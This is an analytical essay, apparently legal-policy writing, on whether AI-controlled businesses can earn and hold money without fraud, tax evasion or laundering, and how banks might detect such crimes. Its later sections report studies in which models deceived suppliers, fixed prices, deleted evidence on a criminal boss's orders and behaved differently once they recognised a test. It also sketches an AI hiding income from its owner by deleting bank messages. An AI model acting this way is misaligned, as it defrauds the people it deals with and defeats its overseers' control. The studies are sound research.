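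The second half of the traditional test also protects clients with unusual preferences. Even if most people no longer cared whether an AI did the work, anyone who read a client's job posting that said "no AI, please" would know that it mattered to her. The owner's instructions could also be damaging evidence. Sotomayor treated the painters' elaborate effort to hide the truth as a sign that they knew it was important. An owner who tells her agent never to admit that it is an AI, because clients would leave, has more or less conceded that it matters to them.

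The tests give different answers depending on what the AI says:

| What the AI tells the client | Traditional test | Essence of the bargain | Did she get what was promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Miller Software will build this", when that is the company's real name | Nothing false | Nothing false | Yes |
| "I'm Anna Miller, a programmer in Ohio", to a client who only asked for working code | Uncertain | Probably not material | Probably |
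| "Yes, I'm a person", to a client who has refused to hire an AI | Material | Disputable | Depends on whether the deal included a human programmer |
| "No AI service will see your data", when the contract forbids it | Material | Probably material | No |
| "I spent 40 hours on this", on an hourly bill for work that took the AI ten minutes | Material | Material | No |

The last of these is the clearest fraud, even though the code may be excellent, because the client has agreed to pay for hours that nobody worked. An AI that charges a fixed price avoids this lie without revealing anything about itself. The Anna Miller profile is the hardest to judge. A jury could convict on it under the traditional test, but it is close enough to the babysitter's lie that an appeals court might want to settle Gorsuch's question first.

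### Silence, platform rules and disclosure laws

An AI can sell under the company's name and describe the service accurately without claiming to be a person or mentioning who writes the code. Courts generally don't treat silence as fraud unless the seller had a duty to speak or took steps to hide the truth. A half-truth is riskier, because the protection *Thompson* gives half-truths doesn't extend to the fraud statutes. If a client asks who will be working on her project and the AI sends only the owner's résumé, a jury could treat the answer as a lie.

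Freelance platforms may require account holders to do the work themselves. An AI that uses such an account breaks the platform's terms, and the platform can close the account or withhold payment. Breaking a contract isn't a crime in itself, but the breach matters to a fraud case if it deceives somebody into paying. Suppose the platform puts a "verified" badge on profiles whose owners have shown identity documents, and the AI's owner gets one with a stranger's passport. A client who relies on that badge has been misled, even if the AI never sent her a false message.

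Some laws require an AI to identify itself, though they often attach civil penalties and not prison:

- California has prohibited certain deceptive bots since 2019. The law applies when someone uses a bot to encourage a sale, intending to mislead the buyer about its artificial identity and deceive her about the content of its messages.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to say so when a customer clearly asks. A company that is buying invoicing software may not count as a consumer.
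- The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect in August 2026, and breaking it can lead to an administrative fine.

An owner could break a disclosure law without defrauding anybody. Such a law could still help a prosecutor in a fraud case, because it might create a duty to speak, which would make silence count as concealment. It would also be some evidence that people care whether they are dealing with a machine. Thomas's stapler example suggests that this evidence shouldn't be conclusive, since the government requires many things that buyers don't care about.

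The UK's Fraud Act has no materiality test, and liability depends more on whether the person was dishonest by the standards of ordinary people. A UK jury might therefore convict over a lie that an American judge would consider immaterial, though those standards could relax as people get used to AI. Silence can also be fraud if the person dishonestly withheld something she had a legal duty to disclose.

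### Why this offense would taint the earnings

Unlike a lie to a bank, a lie to a client brings in the fee. If that lie is wire fraud, the fee is already proceeds of crime when it arrives, and the part of FinCEN's rule on illegal funds covers it.

The amount of criminal proceeds depends on which clients the AI lied to. If it told all ten that it was a person and the lie was material to each of them, the whole $12,000 a month is criminal proceeds. If only three had asked for a human programmer, the amount is $3,600. Costs don't reduce either figure, because the money-laundering statute defines proceeds to include gross receipts.

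Ordinary business spending could then become a crime. An owner who prepays $12,000 for servers with fees she knows came from fraud violates section 1957. A $5,000 server bill is below that section's $10,000 threshold, but paying it with those fees could violate section 1956 if she intends to keep the fraud going.

A bank would probably miss the fraud, because the lie is in a message on a freelance website that it never sees.

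### Programmers who weren't who they said they were

The closest human precedent comes from North Korea, whose government has for years placed programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities and used their wages to fund its weapons programs. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the workers as often highly skilled. Some also steal data or cryptocurrency, but much of the money is pay for programming and other technical work.

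Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, was one of their American helpers. Companies sent laptops to her home for the staff they thought they had hired, and she kept the laptops running so that the work appeared to come from the United States. She labeled each one with the associated company and identity, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies, including a television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. It brought in more than $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per company.

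Chapman pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850.

Her business involved nearly every kind of incidental crime. She took wages from US companies into her own bank accounts, forged payroll checks in the names of the people whose identities the workers were using, and sent money abroad. Employers reported much of the income to the tax authorities under those names, so the real people appeared to have earned wages they never received.

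Later cases follow a similar pattern. The Justice Department reported that Kejia Wang's scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen identities to the workers (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). In separate schemes, two men named Knoot and Prince hosted laptops at home and installed software that let workers control them from overseas (Justice Department). *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes the most recent charges, against Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo.

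| Defendants | Companies affected | Money earned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 in the US, 2 elsewhere | Over $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 months |
| Knoot and Prince | Nearly 70 | Over $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| Didenko | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
| Bostelle and Pena Carrillo | About 70 | Over $3 million | Charged in 2026 |

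These cases account for roughly $27 million over several years. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* estimates that the schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. (DPRK means North Korea.) There have been other prosecutions, but the gap suggests that enforcement did not stop most of the money.

The raids have continued. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers in actions across 16 states. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. By then the schemes had changed. Greig reports that North Koreans increasingly get a job at a Western company and pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. The employer may well receive good work from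 an honest programmer who doesn't know about the scheme. An owner who wins jobs under a human name and passes them to an AI runs a very similar business but pays less for the labor.

### What banks and employers were told to look for

The governments behind the July 2026 alert gave most of their detailed advice to freelance platforms and employers. Some of the signs they list would be visible in payments:

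- the name on the worker's profile doesn't match the name on the payment account;
- the worker asks the employer to pay into a third party's bank account, and the third party keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad;
- the worker avoids direct deposit and asks for cryptocurrency or a money transfer service;
- the worker often changes the account details for receiving pay.

Banks could also use some of the red flags in FinCEN's June 2026 advisory on workers without authorization. One, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, is payroll activity that doesn't match the customer's profile. Chapman's accounts would have been a good candidate for that flag, since one woman was receiving wages from several employers.

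An AI-controlled business with a real owner and a company account might show none of the payment signs that IC3 lists, but it could easily show the others. An AI may stay logged in for days, work more hours than a person could, charge less than the market rate and refuse to appear on video. A client that follows IC3's advice might report an innocent AI business as a suspected North Korean one. The report would bring the business to somebody's attention, but the suspicion would end once the owner showed who she was.

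Employers seem to have found many of these workers themselves. In July 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, discovered that a new programmer was North Korean when his laptop began loading malicious software. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) attributes the growing use of American helpers partly to better detection by private companies. The FBI adds that no single sign is reliable, so employers need several layers of checks.

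It is harder to say how much banks contributed. The IRS credits its own agents and the FBI for the Chapman investigation and doesn't mention a suspicious activity report, but confidentiality could explain that. The length of the alleged Bostelle and Pena Carrillo scheme isn't encouraging, though. Prosecutors say the two hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026 and also helped workers use false documents to verify bank accounts.

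KnowBe4's discovery also depended on the worker doing something hostile. An AI that only writes the code it was hired to write would give a security team less to find.

### Which charges would carry over to an AI

None of the three offenses Chapman admitted depends on sanctions on North Korea. Wire fraud depends on the lie to the employer, laundering on the fraud, and aggravated identity theft on the use of a real person's identity. Didenko pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, and Bostelle and Pena Carrillo face charges of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. All of these offenses could apply to a human who runs an AI in the same way, though identity theft wouldn't if the AI's persona were wholly invented.

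Other charges do rest on sanctions. In December 2024, prosecutors in St. Louis charged 14 North Koreans with conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, as well as with fraud, money laundering and identity theft. The Treasury's own measures are only sanctions. In October 2026 it blocked ten North Koreans and Russians, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*, and also one entity, according to the Treasury's notice. No comparable law prohibits paying for an AI's work, so this part of the precedent doesn't apply to AIs.

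Sanctions probably also help prosecutors prove fraud, even though a sanctions violation isn't an element of it. IC3 warns that an American company that pays a North Korean programmer may itself be breaking the law. Almost any employer would care about that, so a lie about the worker's nationality is clearly material. Being an AI isn't illegal, so a prosecutor would have to show that it mattered to the client for some other reason, such as the confidentiality of her data.

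The cases also leave the hardest question untested, because Chapman, Wang and Didenko all pleaded guilty. Chapman did so in Washington, D.C., where the federal appeals court had held in 2023 that an employee's lies don't defraud an employer who still gets the benefit of its bargain. She might have tried that argument, although the forged checks and stolen identities would have made it unattractive. *Kousisis*, decided three months after her plea, made the argument much weaker.

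A human who gives an AI a stolen identity to show to clients could face the same three charges as Chapman. The informed owner can avoid them simply by selling under her company's real name and telling anyone who asks that an AI writes the code. She would lose the clients who insist on a person, and if all ten insisted, she would have no honest way to earn the $12,000.

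## Can an AI earn and hold money without any of these crimes?

An AI can run a programming business without any of the five offenses, as long as a real owner opens the account, pays the tax and has the AI deal honestly with clients. That refutes premise 2, the claim that AI-controlled earning always involves a crime. But an owner who knows what the AI does can also switch it off, and people worry more about an AI that no human supervises. It is less clear whether that kind of AI could avoid all five offenses.

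The claim that the law leaves an AI no honest way to earn and keep money is structural, and a single lawful arrangement refutes it. Whether an AI seeking profit will break rules even when it has an honest way is a separate, behavioral question. The answer depends on experiments and may change with each new model.

### Five owners and five offenses

The table marks an offense as committed if the arrangement itself involves it, avoidable if the business could operate without it, doubtful if the law or the facts could support either answer, and absent if the offense doesn't arise. "Committed" assumes that at least one human knows what is going on.

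| Variant | False statement at account opening | Misrepresented ownership | Unlicensed money transmission | Tax evasion | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed owner | Avoidable: she can give true details | Avoidable: she can name herself | Avoidable: the company can spend only its own money | Avoidable: she can declare the profit | Avoidable: the AI can sell under the company's name |
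| Deceived owner | Doubtful: her answers were true, but the AI may give the bank false ones later | Absent: she owns the company and thinks she runs it | Avoidable: the AI has no need to forward money | Absent: she doesn't know about the income | Doubtful: the AI may deceive clients, but no human intends it |
| Owner in name only | Avoidable: her own details are genuine | Committed if she fronts for a hidden human; doubtful if only the AI is behind her | Avoidable: the fees can stay in the company's account | Avoidable: whoever owes the tax can pay it | Avoidable: the AI can describe the service truthfully |
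| False identity | Committed: the customer's name is false | Committed: the named owner isn't the owner | Avoidable: the company can spend only its own money | Avoidable in theory: the human behind the name can declare the profit | Doubtful: clients may care whom they are paying |
| Wallet only | Absent: there is no bank | Absent: there is no company | Avoidable if clients and suppliers use cryptocurrency | Doubtful: it may be unclear whose income it is | Avoidable: the AI can tell clients what it is |

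Only three of the 25 cells contain a committed offense, and all three concern the owner's identity. In 14 others, the business could commit the offense but doesn't have to.

A false identity nearly guarantees a crime, because the business can't get its bank account without the lie. However, some appeals courts have limited the main false-statement offense to loans, and there may be no guilty human if the AI invented the owner by itself. The false identity also makes other offenses more likely. The person behind the invented owner could declare the $84,000 of profit on his own tax return, but that would reveal to the government money he had tried to keep out of his name.

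The one serious problem for the owner in name only is her answer about who owns and controls the company. She could solve it by taking real control, with her own login and the right to refuse any payment. She would then be an informed owner, but a hidden human who hired her to keep his name off the papers would no longer want her in that role.

The informed owner earns less by staying within the law. She pays roughly $18,000 a year in tax and loses any client who insists on a human programmer. An AI whose only aim was to buy as many servers as possible would do better without her. But the business can still run legally, and its $66,000 of profit after tax would pay for a lot of computing.

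UK law would change a few cells in the table. An AI that poses as a person is more likely to make its owner guilty of fraud in the UK, because the Fraud Act has no materiality test. A company also breaks the law if it names a front for a hidden human in the public register of owners. The informed owner's row would stay the same.

### When no human is supervising

The deceived owner and the wallet decide whether an unsupervised AI can stay clear of crime.

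The deceived owner's AI might tell the bank that she writes the code, pose as a programmer called Anna Miller and earn $78,000 that never appears on her tax return. All of this could be criminal if she knew about it, but because neither she nor anyone else does, there may be no crime. Her business therefore weakens the structural claim, even though it is dishonest.

This situation probably wouldn't last, because clients may send tax forms, the bank writes to her, and the IRS may eventually ask about the missing income. Once she knows, she can correct the return and supervise the AI, or carry on and become guilty. An AI that wanted to stay unsupervised would have to keep her ignorant, such as by deleting messages from the bank. A human bookkeeper who hid a company's income from its owner and spent it on his own projects could go to prison for stealing it. If an AI did so without any human's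 knowledge, prosecutors would again have nobody to charge.

The wallet offers a route that can be honest as well as free of crime. As Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out, anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can receive and send money on a blockchain, with no identity document and no sponsor. The AI could then operate as follows:

1. It tells clients that it is an AI and quotes a fixed price for the code.
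2. Clients pay the equivalent of $12,000 a month in cryptocurrency into its wallet.
3. It buys computing from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models this way, and mention newer cloud providers that do the same for servers.
4. It never moves money for anyone else.

None of these steps requires a lie or a license. Tax doesn't make a crime necessary either, since a developer with a copy of the keys can pay it, and if there is no such developer, there may be no taxpayer. The claim that an AI must commit one of these crimes to earn and hold money therefore seems to fail, even for an AI with no owner.

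This route is limited, though. Many companies won't pay a supplier they can't identify or sue, and some will worry about breaking sanctions. Xu notes that an agent can't be taken to court and proposes that software hold each payment until the work passes an agreed check. That could reassure a client about the quality of a $1,200 program, but not about who ends up with the money. An AI that needs dollars also faces the licensing problem again if it pays a person to forward them.

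Not holding other people's keys doesn't always protect a wallet's developer either. Molly White reported that lawyers for William Lonergan Hill, a founder of Samourai Wallet, argued that he had believed he was safe because the wallet was non-custodial, meaning users kept control of their own funds. The judge still sent him to prison. Unlike an AI spending its own fees, however, Samourai ran a service for the public.

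### AI-run businesses and wallets so far

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI with money of its own, is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The BBC called it a crypto millionaire in the headline of a 2025 article that Qu and colleagues cite, but humans control the wallet. In ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Truth Terminal's founder, Andy Ayrey, said that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. He also held 1.25 million units of a cryptocurrency called GOAT, which other people had given him.

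In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the chatbot's wallet and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). He discussed with a financial committee how to handle the assets. He described the foundation as a short-term solution and said the ultimate goal was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

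A foundation, unlike a chatbot, can own property, sign contracts and owe tax. Truth Terminal's case is therefore closer to that of the informed owner than to that of the wallet-only AI. Ayrey was at first the obvious person to hold responsible for the wallet, but the foundation and the people who run it have since taken his place. ChainCatcher reported no allegation of an offense. The arrangement fits Xu's general observation that an AI operating through a trust or shell company still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

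Andon Labs' businesses sell ordinary goods. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, controlled by six language models, that had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 people. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a larger business, a San Francisco shop for which Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, and later fired a worker after somebody reminded it of its own rules. The shop has made sales but no profit.

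Andon Labs also runs a café, where a lead agent acts as chief executive and directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Fortune reported that the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers itself. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says there are no human "decision-makers." But Andon Labs is legally responsible. It signed the shop's lease and employs its workers, so a landlord or worker with a complaint can sue the company.

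The shop has come closer to being accused of breaking the law than Truth Terminal has. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Luna lied about signing leases and ordering products, and refers to "potential legal breaches." That phrase is an incident label, not a criminal charge. Lying that an order is on its way looks like wire fraud only if somebody used the lie to get money or property.

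The agents running the fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs' test with real customers, had more freedom and came up with the business ideas themselves. Andon Labs reports that Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. According to Faisal, the rules prohibited cold outreach and human help, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses ran on Andon Labs' platform, so Andon Labs or whichever company holds their bank accounts is presumably legally responsible. Faisal does not mention any alleged offense.

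The Bottleneck Labs agent that sent strangers false bills came closer to a crime, though only a human who had told it to send them could be guilty of wire fraud.

No agent has yet shown that it can support itself financially for long without a human. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents didn't exist. They cite a developer named Benavides whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. That would just cover the $168 cost of running one copy of a model for a week at a dollar an hour. They also mention Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce, but note that most agents with wallets depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies. Those agents' income depends on speculation and could disappear when a platform changes its rules or buyers lose interest.

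These cases show that AI-controlled earning is possible in practice when a responsible company is behind it. None of them is a real example of a wallet-only AI funding itself through honest work.

### Does the pursuit of profit lead models to break rules?

Vending-Bench is the most extensive test of the behavioral claim. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

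Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on six solo runs by each of the three models and four Arena games between them. The models didn't collude on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. The table also includes Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes that model's conduct.

| Model | Average final balance in solo runs | Reported misconduct |
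|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods that it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed |

Most of this is deception about money, so wire fraud is the closest of the five offenses. Some of it would not be a crime even if a human did it. A buyer who falsely claims to have a better offer elsewhere is using an old bargaining trick, and a prosecutor would have to show that the lie was material. Keeping goods without paying for them and lying about agreed terms are harder to defend.

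The misconduct has varied a lot between models, without steadily rising or falling. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 showed only one of these behaviors, price-fixing, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of some of the others: Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

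The August round, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes it, set Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They wrote to each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. (Breaking a promise to keep prices high is, if anything, good for customers.)

An agreement between competitors to fix prices can be a federal crime, though it isn't one of the five incidental crimes. Agents can also keep prices high without an agreement. *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements for Making Market Decisions* (2026) tested agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model in a standard pricing game, where firms set prices each round and cheaper products attract more buyers. The agents tended toward prices above the competitive level even when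 told not to collude. Such tacit collusion is largely legal, according to the paper. A profit-seeking AI may therefore harm its customers without committing a crime that anyone could report.

Rule-breaking also wasn't necessary for profit. In an earlier Arena round, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who had received a faulty item, quoted real prices to its suppliers and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels. The behavioral claim is fairly well supported if it means that many models will deceive somebody when told to make as much money as possible, but much weaker if it means that seeking profit always leads to fraud.

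Simulations are also harder to use as evidence when the model knows it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later run, Claude Fable 5.2 realized that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled details of the paper describing the test. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. A model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more readily than to real people, or it may behave better because it thinks somebody is grading it, and the simulation can't easily show which.

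The model also starts with money and a machine, so the test provides little evidence about whether it would lie to a bank or invent an owner. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service in Make Me a Million-Bench, which suggests that some models are cautious about formalities. Astra also made no sales, and came first only because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

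### Agents that follow criminal orders

In a different kind of experiment, Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models a criminal boss. The models were told that they were monitoring staff messages at SPEBank, a fictional cryptocurrency firm, and that they should obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, planned to tell federal investigators, went to meet the chief executive in the basement and then wrote that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the AI that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages.

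Each model faced this scenario ten times. In 105 of the 160 runs, or 66%, the AI deleted evidence. In 85 of these it first reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence, and in the other 20 it deleted messages with little or no reflection. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted evidence every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

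The study measures obedience to criminal instructions, not how often an AI would think of a crime by itself, because the chief executive had already committed the crimes and asked for the cover-up. It used only one scenario, and the experiments date from January 2026, so newer models may behave differently. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of frontier models still assisting fraud that summer.

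An AI's obedience matters most when a person conceals his role or uses a false identity. Many models might give a bank a false owner's name if he told them to. This makes his crime easier, but he is still guilty, and the crime comes from his plan, not from anything an AI needs to earn money.

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence about deterrence. In the study, language models played 10,000 people with different incomes, ages and backgrounds, and each chose between legal actions and illegal ones such as shoplifting. The simulated crime rate rose sharply when the researchers told the models that people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the threatened punishment grew. The models were predicting what people would do, so the result doesn't show that an AI running its own business would respond to punishment the same way.

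### The chance of at least one offense

Someone might accept that each offense is avoidable and still argue that, with five of them, an AI-controlled business will probably commit at least one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each offense has a 20% chance of occurring in a given business. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 1 - 0.328 \approx 0.67$$

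This is 67%, but how strongly it supports premise 2 depends on how often the offenses occur together. If all five always occur together, the chance is only 20%, because one business in five commits all of them and the rest commit none. If no business commits more than one, the chance is 100%.

The offenses probably tend to occur together, because they often have the same cause. A person who wants to hide gives the bank a false name, lies about who owns the company and is unlikely to declare the profit. Suppose that 10% of businesses have such a person behind them and commit all five offenses. For each offense to keep its overall rate of 20%, it must occur in about 11% of the remaining businesses. If the offenses are independent among those remaining businesses, the chance that a randomly chosen business commits at least one is about 50%.

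None of these figures is an estimate of the real rate, which nobody has measured. An average would also hide the differences in the table above, where the chance is close to 100% for a false identity and could be close to zero for a careful informed owner. Even a rate of 67% would be well below what the structural claim requires, since about a third of businesses would involve no offense.

The behavioral claim is stronger over longer periods. Suppose the AI sends its ten clients a total of 300 messages a month, and each message has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a lie that matters. Over a year of 3,600 messages, the chance of at least one such lie is about 97% if the messages are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that tends to lie will do it repeatedly and another may never lie. An informed owner can reduce the risk by checking what the AI tells clients about prices, hours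 and who does the work. A deceived owner doesn't check these things, so her AI is more likely to tell such a lie and keep telling it.

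## Would the crime be noticed and reported?

A bank can report only what it notices, and most incidental crimes leave little evidence that it can see. A forged passport may fail a check when someone applies for the account. But if a real person opens the account for a hidden owner, nobody files a tax return, or a client wrongly believes she hired a human, the bank usually sees an ordinary software business.

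### One account from application to report

Before a report reaches FinCEN, the bank checks the customer's identity, its software flags something odd about the account, an employee reviews the alert, a compliance officer decides whether to file, and the bank submits the SAR. Most of the evidence has to turn up in the first three steps. For the programming business, each offense would show roughly this:

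| Offense | Identity check | Transaction alert | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement at account opening | A forged document or mismatched number may fail | Usually nothing | A phone call may expose an impostor |
| Misrepresented ownership | Nothing, because the front's passport is genuine | Perhaps large payments to a hidden owner | Perhaps vague answers about the business |
| Unlicensed money transmission | Nothing | Strangers' money that soon leaves again | Payments with no sale behind them |
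| Tax evasion | Nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, because the bank doesn't have the tax return |
| Wire fraud against clients | Nothing | Disputed payments, if clients learn the truth | Invoices for work that the clients did receive |

The bank is most likely to notice the crime during the identity check. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Synthetic Identities* (2026), an article for compliance staff, lists signs of an invented customer. The applicant's face may match a gallery of AI-generated pictures, or look much older than the date of birth suggests. The applicant may also run the webcam through extra software during a live check, or apply from a device that has already opened accounts in other names. A bank can also ask the Social Security Administration whether a name and Social Security number match, which catches a real number attached to an invented name but not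 a thief who has all of a real person's details.

These checks miss a lot. The institute cites an estimate that people opened 1% to 3% of US bank accounts with synthetic (wholly or partly invented) identities. It also warns that some usual signs of a synthetic identity, such as a missing credit score or a short address history, fit people who recently arrived in the country.

Once the account is open, the bank's software compares its activity with what the bank expected. One red flag reproduced in NASCUS's *FinCEN Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions* is a new account with rapid transactions, large payments to risky recipients such as gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or many chargebacks (payments that a customer's bank reverses after a complaint). An AI that turned most of its income into cryptocurrency might raise this flag. An AI that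 received $12,000 from ten regular clients and spent $5,000 on servers probably wouldn't, and its clients would have no reason to request chargebacks if they were satisfied.

The deceived owner is more likely than the front to cause an alert, because she told the bank to expect $500 a month and the account now receives 24 times that. The front, or whoever instructs her, can give the bank the right estimate at the start.

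Banks also report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything. According to the IRS, the main subject had at least one such report in two-thirds of the criminal tax investigations it opened in fiscal 2025. The programming business handles no cash, so investigators would never get this kind of lead on it.

If there is an alert, an employee looks through the customer's file and may write to the customer with questions. The AI handles the company's email, so it can reply within a minute with ten contracts, ten invoices and a description of the software, all of which may be genuine. The employee, who never sees what "Anna Miller" told the clients, will probably close the alert. She will have done her job properly, because the payments do have a lawful explanation.

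According to the institute, an account under an invented name may behave just like a real customer's, and when it defaults on a loan, the bank may write off the loss as ordinary bad debt. The institute therefore recommends that banks check for a false identity after each credit loss. The programming business never borrows, so it never causes a loss that would prompt this check.

A bank that sees only part of a crime may need information from another bank to recognize it. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorism through a voluntary program. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports that year, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned the program. If an owner spread sixteen AI-run companies across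 sixteen banks, there would therefore be a fair chance that no two banks shared information about them.

The compliance officer then decides whether the remaining doubts amount to a suspicion that the bank must report. Few alerts lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. FinCEN confirmed in October 2025 that a bank doesn't have to record why it decided not to file. If the officer doesn't file, whoever reviews the next alert on the account may have no record of the reasons.

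### How many reports, and who reads them?

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs, about 13,000 a day, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of FinCEN data, gives a lower total of about 4.1 million for the calendar year, with banks and credit unions filing slightly more than half. The different dates can't easily explain a gap of 700,000, so the two totals probably measure different things. By either total, a report about the programming business would be one among millions.

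In an analysis of filings from 2021, FinCEN classed about 1.6 million reports, or 42%, as related to identity. The category is broad and includes criminals who impersonate a victim's bank or log in with a stolen password, as well as people who open accounts under false names. The figure is also five years old. But it suggests that a report about a false identity would not be unusual, so people would be less likely to treat it as a sign of something new.

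FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, but it doesn't publish how many reports are read. About 61.4 million of the searches came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, so computers probably ran many of them. Users at 464 agencies made the other 2.5 million through FinCEN's search tool.

A search usually starts with a name, account or address the searcher already has, so it works well for an investigator with a suspect. FinCEN reports that the FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to SARs or cash reports. A search is less likely to find a small software company that no investigator has heard of. Even a correct and complete report on that company could sit in the database until the company's owner came under suspicion for some other reason.

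Some people read reports to find new cases. According to the IRS, the local review teams that IRS Criminal Investigation leads or takes part in seized $385.4 million in assets over three years. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN cautions that its response rate was low, and people who find the database useful may have been more willing to answer.

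In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, however, law enforcement followed up on only about 4% of SARs at the median bank. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they read must be higher, but nobody outside the government knows how much higher.

### The alert on deepfake documents

FinCEN has already asked banks to label one kind of AI-related crime. In an alert on November 13, 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video, audio or text made with AI. Banks had been filing more reports about them since 2023, often because criminals had altered or invented identity documents. According to *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a summary on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, criminals used these cheap forgeries to open accounts and funnel money through them.

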